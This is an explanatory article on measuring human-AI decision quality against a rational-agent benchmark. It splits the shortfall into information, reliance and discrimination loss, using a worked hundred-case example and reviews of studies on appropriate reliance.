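# Reliance Loss and Information Loss in Human-AI Decisions

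## The decision problem and the rational agent used for comparison

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. A radiologist may read a chest X-ray alongside a model's estimate of disease, or a court official may look at a risk score before judging whether a defendant will be re-arrested. Institutions like this arrangement partly because a human stays in control and partly because they hope for *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

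AI advice often improves decisions less than hoped, and the two possible explanations call for different remedies. The person may have used good advice badly, in which case training or a clearer display might help. Or the advice, the case file and the person's own judgement may together have contained too little information for anyone to decide much better without new data or a stronger model. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has developed a way to distinguish these explanations by comparing people's decisions with those of an ideal agent that has the same information and uses it perfectly.

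*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the broadest evidence that human-AI combinations can fall short. This meta-analysis pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and every experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the combination. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.54 when the AI was better, but when the human was better, the combination beat the human by 0.46.

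Results are similar for newer systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone released an automated successor to their earlier analysis, restricted to generative AI and with almost no studies in common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and a gain of 0.53 for human-AI combinations over humans alone. Only 171 of those effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI on its own, and on these the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the human and the AI alone.

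This seems odd, because a person who sees the AI's answer can match the AI by copying it every time. The averages also don't show how much better these teams could have done.

### Why accuracy after the fact is a poor standard

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) judge a decision by its expected payoff given the information available at the time, rather than by its outcome. In their example, someone reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella, but it stays dry. Marking this as an error would confuse the decision with the luck that followed it. They would ask whether, given the forecast, taking the umbrella had a higher expected payoff than leaving it.

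*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a payoff rule that illustrates this. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the chance of rain is 40%. Leaving the umbrella at home loses 40 points on average and taking it loses 30, so taking it is the right choice on every such day, even though about six in ten will be dry.

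People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students judged other people's medical decisions and gambles, knowing both the outcome and everything the decision-maker had known. They rated the same decision higher when it turned out well, an effect Baron and Hershey named outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the first experiment with 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original.

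Over many cases, good and bad luck even out, so average accuracy becomes a fair estimate of how well somebody decides. But to judge whether that accuracy is good, one has to know the best score possible with the information available. Eighty per cent correct may be close to that score on one task and far below it on another, and some of the remaining errors may have been unavoidable with that information.

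### The parts of a decision problem

Calculating that best score requires a full description of the task. The description starts with the *state*, θ, which is the uncertain fact the payoff depends on, such as whether a patient has a disease. A *signal* is anything the decision-maker observes before deciding that may be relevant to the state. Signals include the features of the case, the AI's recommendation, and the answer the person would have given unaided. V is the set of available signals, and v is the values they take in one case.

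The *joint distribution*, π(v, θ), gives the probability of every combination of signals and state. It contains the prior probability of each state, and it also contains everything there is to know about how reliable each signal is and how the signals overlap. After seeing v, an agent who knows π can work out the probability of each state by Bayes' rule:

π(θ | v) = π(v, θ) / π(v)

Here π(v) is the probability of seeing v, summed over all states. The agent then chooses an *action*, a. Once the state θ is known, a *payoff function*, S(a, θ), scores the action. In a yes/no task with one point for a correct answer, the average payoff is accuracy. Other payoff functions give a missed disease a lower score than a false alarm.

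Sometimes the action is itself a probability report, such as "70% likely to be re-arrested". The payoff function then has to reward honesty. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score. Squared error, taken as a penalty, is proper. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Any payoff function can be turned into a proper scoring rule by scoring each reported probability with the payoff of the action that would be best if that probability were correct, so the same framework covers both choices and probability reports.

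The *rational agent* knows π, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent is a benchmark for people's decisions, not a model of how they reason, so the comparison is valid even when they reason quite differently.

This comparison can be unfair because the rational agent knows the joint distribution by assumption, while participants know only what the researchers told them. If nobody explained the scoring, participants will guess at different goals, and their answers won't be comparable. Hullman and colleagues therefore hold that researchers can attribute bias to participants only if they gave them enough information for a rational agent to find the best response. In 39 of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those met the standard in at least one condition.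 Fully disclosing π is often impractical, so researchers may instead show participants a batch of past cases with their outcomes. The fair comparison is then a rational agent who learned from the same batch.

Telling people the outcome after each case would also let them learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had any condition with such feedback. Among conditions where the AI explained its advice, the human-AI combination fell 0.31 short of the better of the human or AI alone without feedback, and came out 0.30 ahead with it. The second figure is uncertain (its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), and no study varied feedback within one experiment, so the difference may have other causes. Still, some of the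 loss in the meta-analysis may have occurred because participants had no chance to learn what the ideal agent knows from the start.

### An example with one hundred cases

An invented example illustrates the calculation. It has 100 yes/no cases, 50 of kind P and 50 of kind Q, and everyone can see which kind a case is. Kind P might be scans from a new machine and kind Q scans from an old one. A human and an AI each recommend an answer, and a correct final answer earns one point. Within each kind, yes and no are equally common, and the human and the AI each wrongly recommend yes as often as they wrongly recommend no. The counts represent true long-run frequencies, so they give the joint distribution without sampling noise.

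| Kind of case | Human and AI | Cases | Human right | AI right | Rational agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | agree | 30 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| P | differ | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Q | agree | 30 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Q | differ | 20 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| All | | 100 | 72 | 76 | 84 |

There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of the human and the AI is right whenever they differ. Their figures in those rows therefore add up to 20.

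In ten of the hundred cases, all of kind P, the AI recommends yes and the human recommends no. The true answer is yes in eight of these, so by Bayes' rule the probability of yes is 0.08 / 0.10, or 80%, and the rational agent answers yes. When the recommendations are the same but the case is of kind Q, the probability of yes is only 30%, so the agent answers no, as the human recommends. When the AI and the human agree, they are right nine times out of ten, so the agent gives their answer. The rational agent therefore follows the AI on P and the human on Q, and gets 84 of the hundred cases right.

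### The benchmark, the baselines and observed performance

That 84 is the *rational benchmark*, the rational agent's expected payoff when it sees the signals V:

R(V) = E[S(a(v), θ)], where a(v) is the action that maximises E[S(a, θ) | v]

No decision rule that uses only V can do better on average. The reason is short. For each value of the signals the agent already takes the action with the highest expected payoff, so any other rule can at best tie on that value, and adding up ties and losses never gives a gain. It follows that an extra signal cannot lower the benchmark, because the agent is free to ignore it. (People given an extra signal can end up worse off.)

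The bound can fail if the analyst leaves a relevant signal out of V. For example, a doctor who notices something about a patient that isn't in V may beat R(V). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, guard against this by assuming that the person's answer before any AI advice is recorded, and including it in V. That answer reflects at least some of what the person privately noticed.

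A ceiling needs a floor to go with it, and the literature has two. The *no-signal baseline* is what the rational agent earns knowing only the prior probabilities:

R(∅) = max over a of E[S(a, θ)]

In the example the baseline is 50, since yes and no are equally common and the agent may as well answer yes every time. Anyone who scores above it must have learned something from the signals, while someone who scores below it may or may not have.

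The *best-single-agent baseline* is the better of always following the human and always following the AI. With H for the human's recommendation and A for the AI's:

Best-single-agent baseline = max(E[S(H, θ)], E[S(A, θ)])

In the example, this is 76, the larger of 72 and 76. It is the threshold for complementary performance, which the teams in the two meta-analyses did not reach on average.

*Observed performance*, B, is the average payoff of the decisions people actually made. If b is the action a person took, then B = E[S(b, θ)]. Suppose the people in the example get 78 answers right after seeing the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues use a scale that runs from 0 at the best-single-agent baseline, here 76, to 1 at the benchmark, here 84. On that scale, the team scores (78 − 76) / (84 − 76) = 0.25. Such a team would count as a success in the meta-analyses, even though it achieved only a quarter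 of the possible gain from teamwork.

Suppose a team gets 74, which is 2 below the AI alone, a shortfall like the average one in the meta-analyses. If the team could see the kind of case, the benchmark is 84 and the team has missed 10 correct answers it could have had. If nobody could see the kind, the best strategy is to follow the AI throughout, because the AI is right in 22 of the 40 disagreements and the human in 18. The benchmark is then 76, only 2 points above the team's score. Comparing the team with the better single party gives the same result in both situations, so it cannot show whether the loss came from how people decided or from the information they had.

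### Information loss

Even the rational agent makes 16 errors in the example. In 6 cases, the human and the AI agree on the wrong answer. In the other 10, they disagree and the agent follows the wrong one, which is the AI in 4 cases of kind P and the human in 6 cases of kind Q. The agent sees the same kind of case and the same two recommendations in other cases that it gets right, so no decision rule using only these signals could recover the payoff lost to the 16 errors. This lost payoff is called the *information loss*.

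Written out, information loss is always a difference between two benchmarks. One can compare the given signals with the state itself, as here, where an agent who knew the answers would score 100 and the loss is 100 − 84. Or one can compare them with some richer but still imperfect set W:

Information loss = R(W) − R(V)

For instance, hiding the kind of case results in a loss of 84 − 76 = 8. The comparison with the state gives the larger figure, but it can be a little misleading because for many tasks no instrument or model will ever reveal the state in advance.

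The team with 78 correct decisions made 22 errors. Information loss accounts for 16 of them. The other 6 are the gap between R(V) and B, which the team could in principle have closed by using the same signals better. That gap can come from following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

### Where the approach comes from, and a warning about names

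*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) describes an experiment as a set of probability distributions over possible observations, one for each possible state. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, it counts one experiment as more informative than another if, whatever actions and losses the statistician faces, any pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Experiments can also be compared by whether adding random noise to the result of one, without looking at the state again, can produce a result of the other. Economists call such a noisy copy a *garbling*. Blackwell proved that an experiment is always more informative than its garblings, and proved the converse for problems with two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) covered the general case with a new proof that did not require a finite number of outcomes.

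An explanation computed from the case features and the AI's recommendation is a garbling of the two. It therefore cannot raise the benchmark for an agent who already sees both, as Guo and colleagues note, but it may well help a real person get closer to that benchmark.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked, because one may be better for catching a disease and the other for avoiding false alarms. Once the payoff function and the joint distribution are fixed, every set of signals gets a number, R(V), so any two can be compared. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this comparison to charts. In its running example, a person decides whether to salt a car park. Failing to salt before a freeze loses 100 points and salting unnecessarily loses 10, so salting is the better choice when the chance of a freeze exceeds one in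 eleven. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of a freeze is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often.

An agent who knows only the average chance, about 8%, never salts and loses 7.96 points per day. An agent who sees the uncertainty salts on the two riskier kinds of day and loses 5.69, so the uncertainty chart is worth 2.27 points per day. A chart that shows only the expected temperature is worth nothing here, since it looks the same every day. This calculation needs no participants, so it can be used to identify a weak experiment before running it. With a payment of one dollar per decision plus a cent per point, reading the uncertainty chart perfectly would raise a participant's expected pay only from 92.0 to 94.3 cents, which is little incentive to read it.

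Wu, Guo, Hartline and Hullman applied the method to AI advice in the 2024 paper on reliance. Their rational agent may only adopt the human's recommendation or the AI's. This restriction rarely matters for yes/no questions, and it changes nothing in the hundred cases. It can matter for probability reports, because an agent might do best with a number between the two. In the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues let the agent choose any action, and they cite the meta-analysis among their reasons for asking what information each party holds. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write the same quantities as losses to be minimised. They define the value of a signal as the fall in expected loss when an agent moves from the best fixed action to the best use of the signal, which is R(V) − R(∅) expressed in terms of loss. Under squared error, this value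 equals the variance in the state that the signal removes, and under logarithmic loss it equals the mutual information between signal and state.

Terminology varies between papers. "Rational baseline" means the no-signal baseline in the 2023 paper and the best-single-agent baseline in the 2024 one. In Wu and colleagues, "information loss" is how far the benchmark for one chart falls below the benchmark for the most informative chart in the study. The most informative chart therefore has no information loss, even if it leaves its readers uncertain. The "discrimination loss" of Guo and colleagues is recoverable in principle, because the signals needed to tell the cases apart were available, although the name may suggest a limit on what anyone could distinguish.

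## Relying on the AI too often, and relying on it in the wrong cases

The team that got 78 of the hundred cases right fell 6 short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues (2024) divide such a gap into reliance loss and discrimination loss by calculating how well an ideal agent would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

### Three roles and one choice

In the construction, a human and an AI each recommend an answer, and a decision-maker sees both recommendations and adopts one. The same person can be both the human recommender and the decision-maker at different times, such as a radiologist who notes a diagnosis, looks at the model's, and then signs the report. Guo and colleagues give the example of an imagined experiment in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants alone, then judge the same 20 again with the AI's prediction shown. Their first judgments are the human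 recommendations, and their second are the decisions.

This replaces the original question, such as whether a defendant will be re-arrested, with the question of whose answer to submit. In this *adoption task* there are only two actions, and each earns whatever the adopted recommendation earns:

- adopting the human's recommendation pays S(H, θ)
- adopting the AI's recommendation pays S(A, θ)

The signals V are the features of the case together with H and A. An agent that sees none of these and knows only how good each recommender is on average has to adopt the same one every time. Its expected payoff, the best-single-agent baseline, is therefore the no-signal baseline of the adoption task.

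### The reliance level

When the human and the AI agree, the decision looks the same whoever the person listened to. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases from its measures of reliance for this reason, and Guo and colleagues likewise define the reliance level over disagreements only. With b for the person's final decision:

γ = Pr(b = A | A ≠ H)

The *appropriate reliance level* is the rational agent's γ. In the example, the agent follows the AI in all 20 disagreements of kind P and in none of the 20 of kind Q, so the appropriate level is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A person over-relies on the AI if their γ is above this level and under-relies if it is below.

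The distance from the appropriate level of reliance is a poor guide to the harm done. If both recommenders were guessing, a person could follow the AI in 10% or 90% of disagreements and lose nothing. So the next step is to measure the deviation by its effect on payoff.

### The benchmark at a fixed reliance level

Suppose the rational agent still knows the joint distribution and sees all the signals, but must follow the AI in a fraction γ of disagreements. Its best expected payoff is the *reliance-constrained benchmark*:

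R(V, γ) = max over a of E[S(a(v), θ)], subject to Pr(a(v) = A | A ≠ H) = γ

where a(v) is always either H or A. To find the best rule, the agent calculates the AI's expected advantage for each disagreement:

E[S(A, θ) | v] − E[S(H, θ) | v]

It then ranks the disagreements from the largest advantage to the smallest and accepts the AI's recommendations in that order until it reaches γ. No other selection of the same number of cases has a higher expected payoff, because swapping an accepted case for a lower-ranked one never raises it.

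In the example, the advantage of following the AI is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points for a disagreement of kind P and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points for one of kind Q. An agent without a constraint follows the AI in the 20 cases of kind P and then stops, because the advantage turns negative. An agent who must follow the AI more often than that also has to follow it in cases of kind Q, and loses an expected 0.4 points in each.

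### The two losses

The constrained benchmark lies between R(V) and observed performance B, and it divides the gap in two:

Reliance loss = (R(V) − R(V, γ)) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (R(V, γ) − B) / Δ

Here γ is the person's observed reliance level, and Δ is the rational benchmark minus the best-single-agent baseline. Δ is the most that combining the two recommendations can add. In the example, Δ is 84 − 76 = 8. If nobody can see the kind of case, the benchmark drops to 76 and Δ is zero, so the fractions are undefined, though the losses in points can still be calculated.

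A person who follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, regardless of the kind of case, follows it in 15 of each kind on average. In P, they get 12 of those 15 cases right, plus 1 of the 5 where they don't follow the AI. In Q, they get 4.5 of the 15 right, plus 3.5 of the other 5. Adding the 54 correct answers from cases where the human and the AI agree gives a score of 75.

An ideal agent who must follow the AI 30 times does so in all 20 disagreements of kind P and 10 of kind Q, and scores 54 + 16 + 3 + 7 = 80. The reliance loss is therefore 84 − 80 = 4 points, because following the AI in ten cases of kind Q loses 0.4 points each time. The discrimination loss is 80 − 75 = 5 points, because the person followed the AI in five cases of kind Q instead of five of kind P, and each such swap loses 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 point. Together with the information loss of 16, these losses account for all 25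 errors. Divided by Δ, the reliance and discrimination losses are 0.5 and 0.625. They add up to more than 1 because the person did worse than the AI alone.

A second person also ignores the kind of case but follows the AI in exactly half of the disagreements. This is the appropriate level, so there is no reliance loss, but the score is still only 74, with a discrimination loss of 10 points. The table adds two people who always do the same thing.

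| AI followed in | Score | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 disagreements | 72 | 72 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 of 40 | 74 | 84 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 of 40 | 75 | 80 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 of 40 | 76 | 76 | 8 | 0 |

None of these four people considers the kind of case when deciding whether to follow the AI. The AI is right in 22 of the 40 disagreements, so their scores rise the more they follow it, and the person at the appropriate level of 50% does worse than the one who over-relies. That level is best only for somebody who can tell when to follow the AI. If a supervisor persuaded the person who scored 75 to cut back to 50% and changed nothing else, that person's score would drop to 74.

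This makes it risky to read the two losses as causes. Guo and colleagues distinguish people who misjudge the AI's overall accuracy, and may need to see its record, from people who don't use the information in each case well, and may need better incentives or a better display. But someone might know that the AI is right in most disagreements without having worked out that the kind of case matters. It would be sensible for this person to follow the AI every time. The whole shortfall of 8 points would then count as reliance loss, even though the person is right about the AI's overall accuracy and the problem is that they can't tell the cases apart.

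The split also depends on whether the calculation pools decisions from different people. Suppose half of a group always follows the AI and the other half never does. The group's average score is 74 and its reliance level is 50%, the same as the second person's, so a pooled calculation would show only discrimination loss. A separate calculation for each person would show only reliance loss, 8 points for one half and 12 for the other. Guo and colleagues fix the reliance level separately for each participant, which gives the more sensible answer here.

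### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Under a more common definition, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This definition does not refer to an ideal agent.

Guo and colleagues find that this common definition leads to a contradiction. In many experiments, the team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers classify the errors by this definition, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow the AI too much.

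The person who scores 75 fits both descriptions. The score falls between the human's 72 and the AI's 76, so following the AI more would have helped. But of this person's 19 errors in disagreements, on average 13.5 come from accepting wrong advice and only 5.5 from rejecting correct advice. Someone who follows the AI three times out of four has many more chances to accept wrong advice than to reject correct advice. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the person over-relies on the AI and loses 4 points as a result, but loses even more by following it in the wrong cases.

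Under the common definition, the rational agent also relies on the AI inappropriately, because its ten unavoidable errors in disagreements count as four cases of over-reliance and six of under-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this standard *outcome-graded reliance* and object to it on similar grounds. They imagine two loan applications with identical features and the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this standard it was appropriate to follow the AI in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. In another of their examples, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI is wrong this time, deferring counts as inappropriate.

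They propose *strategy-graded reliance* instead, under which it is appropriate to accept the AI's advice when one expects the AI to do better than the human. They then ask what information that expectation should use. If the person knows only how accurate each party has been in the past, they should always defer to the more accurate one, so the team can't beat the better of the two. Features of the case can help, as when a photographer overrides automatic exposure because the scene is snowy. The recommendation itself can also help. If an AI rarely gives false positives, a person can accept its positives and check its negatives.

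Guo and colleagues describe this work as the closest in motivation to theirs. They resolve the question by giving the rational agent all the signals in V. They also score each decision by an amount of payoff instead of a yes/no verdict. This matters because following the wrong party loses little payoff when the human and the AI are almost equally likely to be right, and much more when they are not.

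Even perfect outcome-graded reliance is a poor guide to performance. Fok and Weld describe Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both recognise when it is right, and otherwise they use their own answers, which are right 80% of the time for Avery and 50% for Blake. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. In the adoption task, neither has any reliance or discrimination loss, and the difference of 27 percentage points is information loss, because Blake has worse recommendations to choose from.

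Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance. Ten used the common definition, two asked whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful, and ten used a pair of measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. These measures compare the person's first answer with the final one:

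- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases where the person switches to the AI's correct answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases where the person keeps a correct first answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

These measures leave out agreements and separate the two kinds of error, but they lack a benchmark for the best attainable performance. The person with 75 correct answers has a relative AI reliance of 16.5/22, or 0.75, and a relative self-reliance of 4.5/18, or 0.25. The rational agent gets 16/22, about 0.73, and 14/18, about 0.78, so it does slightly worse on the first measure than this person, who ignores the kind of case.

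The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9% (99% interval) compared with explanations based on features alone. The same explanations lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% (95% interval) compared with no explanation. These results are only weak evidence that examples simply made people follow the AI more, because the comparison groups differ and the intervals are wide.

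### Separating amount and quality without a first answer

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates how often people rely on an AI from whether they rely on it in the right cases. The method is for yes/no tasks and doesn't require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Adherence* is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the AI's, including those where the person would have given the same answer anyway. Each level of adherence allows a range of accuracy. If an AI is right in 70% of cases and a person adheres to 70% of its recommendations, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. *Reliance quality* is the position within this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

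Suppose a group using the same AI adheres to half of its recommendations and is right half the time. One kind of explanation reduces adherence to 30%, and another increases it to 90%. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but reliance quality rises from 0.5 to 1 with the first explanation and falls to 0 with the second. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would judge the two explanations equally good.

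The team with 78 correct answers could also have reached that score in different ways. If it followed the AI in 20 disagreements, 14 of kind P and 6 of kind Q, all 6 points of its loss are discrimination loss. If it followed the AI in 30, 18 of kind P and 12 of kind Q, 4 points are reliance loss and 2 are discrimination loss.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that too little adherence can make complementary performance impossible. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who overrides more than 20% of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well they choose which ones to override. Beating it is always possible for a person who overrides some recommendations but fewer than 20%.

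Discrimination loss shrinks as the reliance level approaches 100%, even if the person has learned nothing, because fewer cases remain in which to choose wrongly. Reliance quality allows for this by dividing by the width of the range. For example, the two people who score 74 and 75 both ignore the kind of case. Their discrimination losses are 10 and 5 points, but both have a reliance quality of 0.45.

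The disadvantage is that the top of the range assumes that the true answers are known. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as adherence above the AI's accuracy. The rational agent in the example gives the AI's answer in 80 cases, while the AI is right in 76, so the agent would count as over-relying. Its reliance quality is 0.70, and nobody with the same signals and adherence could do better on average. A low reliance quality may therefore reflect either poor judgement or poor information, and the rational benchmark is meant to distinguish the two.

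### Limits of the split

Guo and colleagues need the person to answer before seeing any AI advice, both to identify disagreements and to include what the person knew in V. Experiments commonly collect this first answer (20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did), but many systems in practice show the advice together with the case. If the same person gives both the first and final answers, they may also just resubmit the first one or copy the AI without thinking. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the measured reliance level is then inaccurate.

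Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can also change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people classified everyday images. Those who answered first followed the advice less often, which brought their rate of following it closer to the AI's accuracy of 59.1%, but their reliance quality and their own accuracy were lower. Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in data on re-arrest predictions, where people who decided first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore improve how often people follow the AI but make them worse at choosing when to follow it.

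Numerical answers cause a different problem, because people can compromise. If a person first reports a 40% chance of re-arrest, the AI reports 70%, and the person settles on 55%, they have moved half of the distance towards the advice. Researchers can count a move as reliance when this fraction is above a chosen threshold. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) marks results at thresholds of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, and the measured reliance depends on which one is used.

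The benchmark can also fail here. If the true probability given the signals is 55%, reporting 55% has an expected squared error of 0.2475, while reporting either original recommendation has one of 0.27. Someone who compromises well can therefore beat an ideal agent who may only adopt one of the two recommendations, in which case the discrimination loss is negative. Letting the agent choose any number removes this problem, but then we no longer have a simple reliance level to hold fixed.

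Even in yes/no tasks, a discrimination loss doesn't show whether the person misjudged the AI or themselves. The person with 75 correct answers follows the AI in 15 of the 20 disagreements of kind Q, where it is usually wrong. They may overrate the AI on these cases or underrate themselves. Exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement, so the choice shows only which one the person thought was more likely to be right. They need to learn about the AI's accuracy if they overrate it, or about their own if they underrate themselves. Guo and colleagues leave separating these two causes to future work.

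They also accept that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other, and their framework doesn't predict how. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use a model that can make such predictions. It comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well observers tell a signal from noise. Its two parameters are how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and their general tendency to accept advice. The model can therefore predict what would happen if people took more advice without getting better at judging it.

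Data from more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets suggest that people often rely on the AI too little. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Such disagreements made up about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those 34. On these averages, people ended up correct in about 17 or 18 of the 34, so they would have been right more often if they had always switched to the AI's answer.

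Berger and colleagues conclude that people can't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough, but their model has no rational benchmark. In disagreements among the hundred cases, even the ideal agent accepts 22% of the wrong advice and only 73% of the correct advice. We can't tell how much of the weak discrimination in the ten datasets is people's fault without knowing how well anyone could have done with the signals they had.

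## Estimating the best achievable performance from data

The hundred cases came with their true frequencies. In a real study nobody knows the joint distribution, so researchers have to estimate R(V) from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded decisions. For each value of the signals, they need to know how likely each state is, or at least how likely the human and the AI are to be right. How well they can learn this depends mainly on how often the same signals recur.

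### Counting cases with the same signals

If there are few possible signals, counting is enough to estimate the benchmark. In the example, the kind of case and the two recommendations combine in only eight ways. A researcher can sort the cases into these eight groups, find the action that earned the most in each, and average the payoffs of those actions over all cases. Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark this way in their 2024 paper on reliance when there are few signals.

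The estimate tends to be too high, because the researcher picks the best action after seeing how the cases turned out. Suppose the human and the AI disagree and are equally likely to be right, so that no rule can be right more than half the time. In ten such cases, one of the two will usually be ahead by luck, and choosing whichever it was gives 62% correct on average. The figure is 54% with a hundred cases and 100% with a single case. In symbols, if S̄(a) is the average payoff of action a in the sample,

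E[max over a of S̄(a)] ≥ max over a of E[S̄(a)]

The excess shrinks as more cases share the same signals.

### When every case looks unique

Images, free text and long lists of features almost never repeat exactly. If the researcher still counts outcomes for each combination of signals, each case is the only one with its signals, so the simulated agent effectively has the outcome before it decides. Guo and colleagues deliberately use this calculation as an upper bound on the benchmark.

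In the example, suppose the researcher has the full scans and doesn't know that only the machine matters. Because no two scans are identical, the agent can follow whichever party the data show was right in each of the 40 disagreements. It still makes 6 errors where the human and the AI agree on a wrong answer, because it may only adopt one of their recommendations. The estimated benchmark is therefore 54 + 40 = 94, but the true benchmark is 84. An agent free to choose any answer would appear to score 100.

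The person from the earlier example follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and scores 75. An agent with this false foresight and the same reliance level follows the AI in all 22 cases where it is right and 8 of the 18 where it is wrong, and scores 54 + 22 + 10 = 86. The estimated reliance loss is then 94 − 86 = 8 points, up from 4, and the estimated discrimination loss is 86 − 75 = 11 points, up from 5. The ten extra points come from chance errors that nobody could have avoided with these signals, but the researcher has counted them as poor judgement.

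Dividing by Δ can hide the problem because Δ also rises, from 8 to 18. The two losses have doubled in points, but after division they are 0.44 and 0.61, close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.625.

The true rational agent, which scores 84, would also look careless by this standard. It follows the AI in 20 disagreements, so it would have a reliance loss of 2 points and a discrimination loss of 8. In a yes/no task, the upper bound amounts to the common definition of appropriate reliance, which the rational benchmark was meant to replace.

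### Grouping similar cases

Guo and colleagues get a lower bound by grouping similar signals and treating each group as a single signal. Their example uses k-means, an algorithm for signals written as lists of numbers. It starts with k centre points, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher then counts within groups as before. An agent who sees the full signals could group them the same way and ignore everything else, so the true benchmark for the grouped signals cannot exceed R(V).

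The estimate depends heavily on the number of groups. With one group, the agent can only follow the better party throughout, which gives 76 in the example. With as many groups as cases, the estimate returns to 94. Guo and colleagues use cross-validation to choose a number in between. They work out the best action for each group on one part of the data and test those choices on the rest. More groups raise the payoff but also widen the gap between results on the two parts, so the researcher has to balance these effects.

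Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this into a fixed rule. They try many different numbers of groups and keep the grouping with the highest payoff, provided that the training payoff exceeds the test payoff by less than 0.01. They also group the features separately within each combination of AI prediction and explanation type. Otherwise a group could mix cases with different predictions, and the prediction would seem to add information even though the AI computed it from those same features.

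Grouping errs in the opposite direction from the upper bound, by setting the benchmark too low. For example, if the algorithm groups scans by brightness and this mixes scans from the two machines evenly, the benchmark falls to 76. The table shows three ways to split the 25 errors made by the person who scores 75.

| Treatment of the scans | Benchmark | Constrained benchmark | Information loss | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
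|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan unique | 94 | 86 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grouped by machine (correct) | 84 | 80 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Machines mixed | 76 | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the loss from the person's failure to consider the kind of case is now counted as information loss. A hospital might then pay for a better model even though the missing information was already on the screen.

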